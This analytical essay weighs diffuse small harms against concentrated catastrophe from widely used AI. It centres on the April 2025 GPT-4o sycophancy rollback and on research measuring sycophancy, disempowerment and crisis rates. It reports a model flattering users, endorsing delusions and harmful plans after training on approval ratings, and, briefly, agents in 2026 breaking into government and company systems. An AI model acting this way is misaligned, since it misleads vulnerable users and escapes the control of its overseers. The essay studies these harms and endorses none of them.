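# Diffuse Small Harms and Concentrated Catastrophe in Judging Early AI Failures

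## The dispute, and three ways a harm can be spread

Diffuse harm is spread over many people, each of whom bears a small loss or a small risk. Concentrated catastrophe is grave harm to very many people from one event or one common cause. An AI system with a billion users could leave every user a little worse off, or it could, rarely, do something terrible to a large share of them at once. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether enough small harms can equal a great one. The question now matters in practice because AI developers release their systems early and to very large numbers of people, and they defend this partly by arguing that the failures of early systems are small enough to learn from.

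### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and it finished the rollout the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, and ChatGPT had a single default personality for all of them.

Users soon noticed that ChatGPT had begun praising virtually any idea, and some replies supported delusions and destructive plans, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

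This behaviour is called sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode connects it with training, in which a model can pick up tricks that please the people who rate its answers without making the answers any better. Something close to that happened in April. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes replies to prompts, reward signals score the replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fuller account published on 2 May, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself,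 together weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good on the whole, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the signals from users were positive. It later described this as the wrong call. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval, so the live comparison was poorly suited to revealing sycophancy.

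OpenAI fully withdrew the update about five days after first releasing it. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

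### What OpenAI concluded, and what its critics object to

The episode can look like a success for a particular way of developing AI. The company released a faulty model, the public found the fault within days, and the company withdrew the model. In its May account, OpenAI similarly concludes that tests before release will not catch everything, and that real-world use helps to find subtle problems, such as a change of tone.

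That remark reflects a general policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps so that developers find and correct failures while the systems are still limited. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published some weeks before the sycophantic update, states the policy most fully. OpenAI says there that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do all the intellectual work a person can, to arrive in a jump. That expectation made it sensible to treat existing systems with more caution than their apparent power called for, so the company at first held back its early model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, developers make the next system safe by learning from the present one. OpenAI's older *Planning for AGI and beyond* supplies the premise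 about the size of the harms, saying that a gradual transition lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

According to the argument for gradual release, AI systems improve in steps, and some of their faults appear only in real use. The faults of today's systems do limited damage, which developers can notice and repair. What they learn from the repair helps them make the next, more powerful system safe. Releasing systems in steps is therefore safer, on this argument, than holding them back until developers have resolved every doubt in theory.

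In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledges risks ranging from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. If a future model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company might test it in secure settings or limit it to trusted users. OpenAI has kept its policy despite incidents much more serious than a model flattering its users. In 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of control and broke into government systems and several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report, Altman described these events in November 2026 as lessons in a learning process and said that facing reality is the only way the company knows to make the technology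 safe.

A good deal hangs on the word "small", and it is open to attack from several sides.

The simplest objection is that although the April update may have done a typical user almost no harm, a small harm multiplied by a very large number of users may not be small. Suppose it wasted one minute of life for each of the 500 million weekly users, or about 950 years in total. The number of users has grown since then, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts it at 1.2 billion a week. Researchers have measured some of the real effects of sycophancy, and the size of those effects matters far more than an invented minute. Whatever the figure, though, the objection depends on whether it is right to multiply a small harm by the number of people affected.

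Another complaint is that focusing on the typical user overlooks a minority for whom the harm is not small. Altman had called the updated model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Winecoff (2025), a fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, replied in *Artificial Sweeteners* that treating the problem as irritating cheerfulness plays it down. Users had reported that the model encouraged them to stop taking their medication or to lash out at strangers. Even milder flattery can seriously harm someone whose illness already distorts how they see themselves, because it confirms thoughts that a good adviser would challenge. This argument does not depend on adding up small harms across half a billion users.

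A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, objects on different grounds again. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* grants that the future of AI is uncertain, and takes the most important uncertainty to be whether AI will cause human extinction. The researcher argues that if there is a decent chance it will, the developer should wait until it knows how to build the system without that result, rather than forge ahead and work things out on the way.

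The dispute is also about the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the company's safety statement subtly biases it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If Brundage has read the statement correctly, diffuse harms are especially unlikely to prevent a release, because it is very hard to prove incontrovertibly that many people would each lose a minute.

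A minute lost by everyone, an occasional ruined life, and the extinction of humanity are very different harms. Critics could easily run complaints about them together and conclude that early AI failures are "not really small". Separating them requires a few definitions.

### Harm, baseline and expected harm

On the comparative account that many philosophers use, an AI system harms a person if it leaves that person worse off than he or she would have been without it. How the person would have fared without the system is the baseline, and it is hard to specify. For the April update, one natural baseline is the earlier version of GPT-4o, since users would otherwise have had that. Judging whether ChatGPT as a whole does harm requires a different baseline, in which users ask a friend, search the web, ask a rival chatbot or ask nobody. A person with no other source of medical advice might be better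 off with a flattering chatbot than with none, but worse off than with the previous version of the same chatbot.

The baseline also determines which bad outcomes count. If a patient would have stopped taking a medicine anyway, a reply applauding that decision was bad but did not make the patient worse off than the baseline. If the patient was wavering and the reply persuaded them to stop, it did make them worse off, even though the transcript could be identical in both cases.

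Most users also gain something from the system. It seems fair to weigh a user's gains against that same user's losses. Weighing one user's gains against another's losses needs much more justification, and some moral philosophers reject it.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the people exposed. For N people, where person i has a probability pᵢ of suffering a harm of size hᵢ, the formula is

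E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + p_N h_N

and where everybody faces the same risk of the same harm it shrinks to E = N × p × h.

Someone would have to find out the value of each term in that product. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists harms that journalists and researchers have connected with sycophantic chatbots, among them financial and medical harm, emotional dependence, delusional thinking, reinforced bias and self-harm. The list shows that such harms have been publicly reported, but it gives no rates, so nobody can compute an expected harm from it. The paper's open questions for AI companies reflect this gap. They include how many complaints about sycophancy the companies have received and what they have found out about its effects on the general population.

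Expected harms add up in the same way whether or not the risks are related. If each of two people has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a leg, the expected number of broken legs is 0.2, whether they are strangers in different cities or passengers in the same car. Expected harm therefore doesn't show whether people are likely to be hurt separately or together.

### One total, three patterns

The words "diffuse" and "concentrated" blur at least three patterns:

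- **A**: a small certain loss for everyone.
- **B**: a small independent risk of grave harm for each person.
- **C**: a small chance that everyone suffers grave harm together.

To compare the three ways a harm can be spread, we can give each the same expected harm and see what differences remain. Suppose a system has a billion users, and a death counts as the loss of 40 years of life.

| Pattern | What each user faces | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance that nobody dies |
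|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a sure loss of about 21 minutes | 40,000 years, equal to 1,000 deaths | 0 | certain |
| B | a one-in-a-million risk of death, independent of other users | 1,000 deaths | about 32 deaths | practically none |
| C | a one-in-a-million chance of dying along with all the others | 1,000 deaths | about 1,000,000 deaths | 999,999 in a million |

Pattern B is the easiest to calculate. The number of deaths follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in many tosses of a very lopsided coin. Its mean is Np, here 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the mean, is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 31.6. So in 95 cases out of 100, the toll would be between roughly 940 and 1,060. Nobody can predict who will die, but it is nearly certain that about a thousand people will. Even so, people might not notice the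 extra deaths, because several million out of any billion people die in an ordinary year, and these thousand would be scattered over many countries and causes.

In pattern C, all N users die with probability p, and otherwise nobody does. The mean is again Np, or 1,000. The standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)), which is a billion times roughly one thousandth, or about a million. Neither figure is a possible death toll, since almost certainly nobody dies, and if anyone does, a billion people do. Statements such as "a thousand expected deaths" are therefore correct here but can still badly mislead readers.

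Pattern A involves no chance. To reach the same total, each user's sure loss t must satisfy N × t = N × p × 40 years. The number of users cancels, leaving t = p × 40 years. Forty years contain about 21 million minutes, and a millionth of that is 21 minutes. A billion losses of 21 minutes total 40,000 years.

This last calculation assumes that a death and a loss of 21 minutes can be measured on one scale, so that enough small losses are as bad as a death. It also assumes that the losses are of the same kind, but a sycophantic chatbot doesn't shorten anyone's life by exactly 21 minutes. It might waste someone's time, cause a little distress, or lead to a slightly worse decision, and somebody then has to judge that the effect is about as bad as losing 21 minutes. The figure of 40 years lost per death is also a convention. With 20 years per death, the equivalent loss would be about ten and a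 half minutes.

Still, the two familiar words obscure a similarity between patterns B and C. Before anything happens, each user has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in either pattern, so a user who cared only about his or her own survival would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The two patterns differ only in whether the users' fates are tied together. Pattern A does change the individual's situation, because it replaces the risk of death with a trivial harm that is certain.

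The objections to calling early failures "small" involve different patterns of harm. Someone who multiplies a wasted minute by half a billion users is thinking of pattern A. Winecoff's vulnerable users belong mostly to pattern B, though their risks differ greatly from one person to the next. MIRI's concern is pattern C, with all of humanity in place of the users. Evidence that settles one of these disputes may not help settle another. For example, a survey showing that the average user lost no time to flattery would answer the first objection but not the other two.

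### Why a shared model ties users together

Few real cases are purely B or C. Correlated failure lies between them and affects many users together because they share one model.

If a billion people each ask a different friend for advice, many of the friends will flatter them, but for unrelated reasons and on different days, and no single event will make all the friends worse advisers within days. ChatGPT's users all get advice from the same system. In April 2025, one change to its training process altered the advice given to all of them within two days. The change had to pass only one company's tests before release, so a gap in those tests affected every user. OpenAI later said that "so many people depending on a single system for guidance" gave it a responsibility to adjust.

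Statisticians have a formula for the effect. Let ρ be the correlation between the fates of any two users, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The standard deviation of the death toll is then

√(Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]).

With ρ = 0 this is the formula for pattern B, and with ρ = 1 it is the formula for pattern C. Even a tiny correlation moves the result far from B, because the formula multiplies ρ by nearly a billion. A correlation of one in a million, too small for any study of individual users to detect, raises the standard deviation from about 32 deaths to about 1,000. That is as large as the expected toll, so "about a thousand" is no longer a reliable forecast.

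Suppose, more concretely, that an update has a one-in-a-hundred chance of containing a hidden flaw that would give each user a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, and that nobody dies without the flaw. Each user's overall risk is still 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. The expected toll is also still 1,000, but ninety-nine updates in a hundred kill nobody and the other kills about 100,000 people. The standard deviation is close to 10,000. If the flaw becomes rarer and proportionally deadlier, the case moves closer to C, until a one-in-a-million flaw kills every user.

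Such a flaw could also pass a small trial. If a developer tested the flawed update on 10,000 people, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that none of them died, and a single death among so many would look like a coincidence.

Not every fault in a widely used model is a potential catastrophe. Users of a shared model are exposed to the same fault, but its effect on each of them depends on who they are. The same flattering reply that amused one user could unsettle another who was ill. The April update was a correlated failure, yet most people exposed to it presumably got nothing worse than some undeserved praise. To fit pattern C, the flaw would have to be deadly to nearly everyone it touched, or the system would have to cause a single event that reached people regardless of their circumstances, such as the collapse of a service on which everybody relies. A shared model can also be fixed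 for everyone at once, which would be impossible if the flattery came from a billion separate friends. OpenAI restored the earlier version for all its users in about a day.

### The questions that the arithmetic leaves open

The three patterns have the same expected harm by construction, so anyone who thinks one is worse than another must appeal to something else.

For pattern A, it is unclear whether adding up the losses makes moral sense. The total may be 40,000 years, but no one loses even an hour. A thousand deaths may or may not be worse than any number of lost quarter-hours. The harm may also be ongoing and low-level across a population, with no single incident marking its start or end, which would make it hard for a developer to measure or for a regulator to require anyone to report.

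People disagree about Pattern B because some judge an act ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, and others judge it ex post, by the harms people end up suffering. Beforehand, each user faces a risk no larger than those people accept without much thought when they travel. Afterwards, a thousand people are dead, and anyone who did the calculation knew this would happen. It is not obvious which view should guide the decision to release the system, or whether it matters that no one could have known in advance who would die.

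Pattern C raises the question of whether a billion deaths at once are worse than a billion separate deaths, because of what else would be lost with them. It also matters whether the harm is recoverable, meaning that some named party can later regain its former condition. The dead cannot, but a population or humanity at large might. Pattern C also poses a problem for iterative deployment. A developer who releases a system with this kind of risk will almost certainly observe no deaths, year after year, whether the chance of disaster is one in a million or one in a thousand. It is therefore unclear what the developer could learn from the record in time to use it.

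## What has been measured of small harms from AI in wide use

Estimating the expected harm from a chatbot requires the number of users, the probability of the harm and its size. Companies publish the number of users, but the other two have to come from research, which has mostly taken two forms. Academic researchers run experiments that measure the effect on an average participant, so they can detect a slight loss that nearly everyone suffers. AI companies search huge numbers of real conversations for signs of serious trouble in a few of them. Both kinds of result have gaps, so multiplying them by several hundred million users, as people are tempted to do, gives a figure that is hard to interpret.

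### One flattering conversation

Some of the most careful experiments concern sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. They gave 11 widely used models more than 11,000 questions and statements about things people had done or meant to do. The models endorsed these actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did.

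Two thousand of these cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers used only cases in which the forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with that person 51 per cent of the time. Another set covered harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models approved of these acts in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear side.

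An agreeable reply does harm only if it changes what somebody thinks or does, so Cheng and colleagues tested for such changes in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a model that either took their side or did not. All participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies on these ratings, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

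| Experiment | People | Conviction of being in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

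The live chat deserves the most weight because its participants were talking about their own lives. It also produced the smallest effects. Willingness to repair the conflict fell by about half a point, or 10 per cent, which is little more than a third of the fall in the first experiment but still a lot for one short conversation. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it about 13 per cent higher. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

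The researchers took all these measurements immediately after the conversation. Nobody knows whether the people who felt less like apologising had apologised by the end of the week, or whether a friend had changed their minds. The ratings also measure intentions, which people do not always act on.

The experiments compared a sycophantic model that took the user's side with a model that disapproved, so some of the measured difference may come from criticism making people humbler than they would have been if left alone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one, which presented several points of view and neither agreed nor disagreed. In this experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make users more inclined to blame the other person in a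 conflict or less able to see that person's side.

The two teams asked somewhat different questions, so their results do not contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues also give reason to doubt that neutral replies are harmless. When they tried some, readers often took them as quiet approval. If so, a bland chatbot does part of the same damage as a flattering one, and comparing the two hides that part. Either way, the harm looks larger if the user would otherwise have consulted a frank friend than if they would have consulted a more even-handed chatbot. We cannot tell from the experiments which of these most users would have done.

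### Weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial, with 1,364 American adults over three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and a control group used no assigned chatbot. Users of the sycophantic model reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A randomly chosen user of the neutral model would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and its mood was no worse.

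This finding is about the closest in the research to pattern A, a small loss for everyone. People with weak social ties or agreeable personalities did not respond more strongly than others on the trial's main outcomes, such as whether they would turn to the AI or to friends for advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effects this small can add up to a meaningful effect across hundreds of millions of users.

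There are reasons to be cautious about that sum. The researchers instructed their model to be sycophantic and chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, because flattery would matter most there, whereas ordinary use includes a lot of coding and holiday planning. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure in the trial, meaning that the researchers had planned to look at it but had not based a main hypothesis on it. The 0.19-point difference is relative to the neutral chatbot. People without a chatbot filled in surveys only at the beginning and the end, so no week-by-week comparison with them is possible.

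*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Those whose conversations turned personal came to prefer AI over humans for discussing personal matters, while the others showed no such shift. In two shorter experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to a human or an AI listener, regardless of which they had asked for. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally wanted a human.

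Whether that is a harm depends on what the person gives up. A man who stops confiding in his sister because a chatbot is easier may have lost something, while a man with nobody to confide in has probably gained. Shi and colleagues measured the change in preference, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Trials of longer use have found little effect on well-being in either direction. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues spent a month comparing AI systems that sought a relationship with the user to systems that avoided one. The relationship-seeking systems slightly improved people's mood during conversations, by about two and a half percentage points. The improvement faded with repetition and brought no benefit to emotional or social health.

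In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days to test whether a model that remembers its user has more influence. They found that most of the changes in participants, including a growing sense of closeness to the AI, came from repeated exposure and had little to do with memory. Every participant used an AI, so the trial does not show how they would have fared without one.

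### Searching real conversations for serious trouble

An experiment with a thousand participants will usually miss a harm that affects one user in ten thousand. To study harm to the vulnerable minority Winecoff worried about, researchers need records of real use, which the AI companies hold.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define by three things that can go wrong for a person in a given situation: holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. After an initial screening, a model graded the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe", so the researchers did not have to read users' messages themselves.

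Sharma and colleagues mainly graded disempowerment potential, which can be high even when nobody is harmed. They give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could use that power to lead the patient astray, but a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, a conversation in which Claude writes every message a user sends to a girlfriend has high potential, but if the messages express what the user really wants to say, nobody has been harmed.

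Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). In one cluster of these, Claude agreed over dozens of exchanges that technical glitches and coincidences proved a conspiracy against the user. In about one in 300 conversations, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, but this figure doesn't measure how Claude responded.

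The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs and often acted on them. In another 0.018 per cent, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, sometimes saying that it hadn't been them. The researchers looked for actual harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that ended in harm.

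Sharma and colleagues think these figures probably understate the harm. Someone who regrets a message the next morning may never return to the conversation to say so, and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy will not report that belief as false. That seems right, but grading errors could also make the figures too high. When the researchers compared the model's grades with human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level of each other. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and at rates this low, grading a few moderate cases as severe would noticeably change the result. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

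The rates are also shares of conversations, and they can't be converted into shares of people, because one person in a bad state may have forty conversations in a week and another may have one. The risk also varies by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

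Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. People had begun to use Claude more for personal matters, but this cannot fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within personal topics. The data do not show whether the models became worse in this respect, users grew more willing to confide in Claude, or different users started leaving ratings.

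Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. Approval was also above average where there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. It fell well below average only where users had acted and come to regret it. A company that monitors user ratings will therefore notice harms such as a regretted message to an ex-partner, but will count a conversation that affirmed a conspiracy theory as a success. OpenAI had used ratings of this kind in training its April 2025 update.

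### What 560,000 users a week means

The most widely repeated numbers about harm from chatbots come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week around 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, around 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. These groups overlap somewhat.

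Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users:

- 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer percentages. If the old ones still held for the 1.2 billion weekly users it had in 2026, they would amount to 840,000 and 1.8 million users a week. That assumption is doubtful, since both the models and the users have changed.

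These are very large numbers of people in serious trouble, but they neither support nor refute the claim that ChatGPT harms over a million people a week.

OpenAI's percentages don't show how many crises ChatGPT adds, partly because they have no comparison group. People were psychotic, manic and suicidal before chatbots existed, and in any group of 800 million, some will be in crisis in a given week, whatever product they share. ChatGPT could be adding many crises, adding none, or preventing more than it causes.

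Another reason is that detecting a rare condition produces many false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 400,000 of the 800 million users (0.05 per cent) show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the rest. It would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 wrongly. The total of about 560,000 matches the published share of 0.07 per cent, but more than four in ten of those flagged would be false alarms, and the system would have missed 80,000 people who needed help. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a great deal.

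Finally, the published figure of 1.2 million does not separate people whom ChatGPT helped from people it harmed. It includes both someone who writes about suicide, receives a crisis line number and calls it, and someone whom the model encourages toward suicide.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, which had by then replaced GPT-4o as the default, had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those showing emotional reliance. Even if the estimates are sound, they can't be converted into a number of people, because OpenAI did not give the rate of such replies in real use before the update. If one in ten of the 1.2 million had been getting a faulty reply each week, a 65 per cent cut would leave 42,000 people still getting one, whereas a starting rate of one in a hundred would leave 4,200.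 OpenAI did publish absolute scores on deliberately hard test conversations, where compliance on mental health rose from 27 to 92 per cent, but it warned that such tests do not reflect ordinary use.

OpenAI drew up the standards itself, working with clinicians, and the clinicians who graded replies agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Whether a reply meets the standards does not determine whether it helps or harms the user.

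### Trials of AI advice

Only a comparison group can separate a chatbot's effects on people from what would have happened anyway. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

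Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, and the rate was still above 60 per cent for high-stakes advice. Yet the advice made little difference to how they felt. They felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up.

Between the trial's first session and the follow-up, roughly 6 to 8 per cent of participants got worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, by enough to pass a clinical threshold or to count as a reliable deterioration. The rate was about the same in every group, including the people who had chatted about hobbies, since some people's mood gets worse in any few weeks. Without a comparison group, someone could multiply 7 per cent by 800 million users and report that 56 million decline after asking ChatGPT for help, as if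 the advice were the cause.

The trial also doesn't show that the advice harmed nobody. The researchers used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 participants, or nearly one in a hundred, would have received at least one. The hobby group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial compares two uses of AI and provides little evidence about how using AI compares with not using it. If the nine groups were roughly equal in size, the hobby group had only about 250 people, and the trial could easily have missed a true difference of three percentage points in the rate of decline. Among 800 million users, that difference would amount to 24 million people.

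In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) chose a baseline closer to everyday life. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

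People who used a model were no better than those without one at deciding what to do, and were worse at identifying what might be wrong. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a model. When the researchers gave the models the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. Much of that accuracy was lost in conversation with users. In a sample of 30 exchanges, 16 began with a message that left out important symptoms. Users also often failed to pick out the correct suggestion from among the wrong ones. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

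Nobody in this experiment was ill, and people may describe their own symptoms more carefully than symptoms they have read about. The models are also old. The result is still useful for estimating harm because it shows that a model's knowledge can be a poor guide to its effect on users. Most people in every group also chose the wrong course of action, so a reasonable baseline may already be bad.

Patients may fare differently when a clinician uses the AI on their behalf. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with AI assistance. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the assisted group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it, but the confidence interval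 ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which is compatible with a considerable benefit or a slight harm. The researchers found no serious harm attributable to the AI.

Some research has found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial in which American college students benefited from an app built to support their well-being, though its designers regard the evidence as preliminary. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from AI models above the most popular Reddit answers for effectiveness and warmth, but did not assess what happened to people who took the advice. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports an analysis by the economist Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to recommendations based on standard economic models. The advice was weaker on how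 to adjust spending after a loss of income.

We can learn little about a general chatbot from an app designed by specialists, and a gain in someone's pension doesn't obviously make up for a quarrel with their brother. Still, any estimate of a general chatbot's net effect on its users has to include these gains. An estimate based only on the sycophancy experiments will show a net harm because it counts only harms.

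### What a total would need

Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20 per cent of users regularly ask chatbots for personal advice. Of ChatGPT's 800 million users, that would be up to 160 million. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a loss of social satisfaction of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. If 160 million people each lost that much, the total would be about 30 million points.

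The effect per person is the best-supported part of this calculation, but even that comes from a model instructed to flatter. The duration is much less certain. The trial lasted three weeks, and nobody has shown whether the loss grows over years of use, levels off or disappears as people get used to the chatbot, or whether it continues after they stop using it. A loss that lasts ten years is more than 170 times as long as one that lasts three weeks.

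The baseline is also in doubt, because the 0.19 points are relative to a neutral chatbot that most people do not have. Compared with using no chatbot, the effect might be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign. The figure also leaves out offsetting benefits. A chatbot may have helped the same users sleep better or write a successful letter to a landlord, but no trial has followed one group of people through everything they use a chatbot for. There is also no agreed way to compare 30 million points of satisfaction with a death.

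For rare, serious harms such as suicide or psychotic breakdown, there is less doubt about the size of the harm, but there is no measure of how much a chatbot adds to its probability. Suppose that using a chatbot raised the rate of clinical decline from 7.0 to 7.1 per cent. Among 800 million users, that would be 800,000 more people. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference d from a base rate p. Here that is 16 × 0.07 × 0.93/0.001², or slightly over a million people in each group. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people altogether.

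Two million participants would be more than any university could recruit, but only a quarter of one per cent of OpenAI's weekly users in late 2025. A company could create a comparison group by releasing an update to a random million users some weeks before everyone else. It would still need to find out how those people were doing, which thumbs-up ratings don't measure. An update that reaches everyone within two days, as the one in April 2025 did, soon leaves no comparison group.

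## The argument that small harms add up

Even if researchers could measure exactly how much each of a billion people loses by using a chatbot, it would still be an open question whether a billion tiny losses can be as bad as a single death. According to full aggregation, the view that enough small harms to different people always outweigh one grave harm, they can. Utilitarians usually hold this view because they judge outcomes by total well-being, but the main arguments for it do not assume utilitarianism.

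### Torture and dust specks

A famous test case comes from *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a blog post of 30 October 2007 by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He asked whether it would be worse to torture one person for 50 years or to put a dust speck in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion levels high. The question assumes that the specks have no further effects, such as causing a car crash. Yudkowsky later said he chose a number large enough to make calculation unnecessary.

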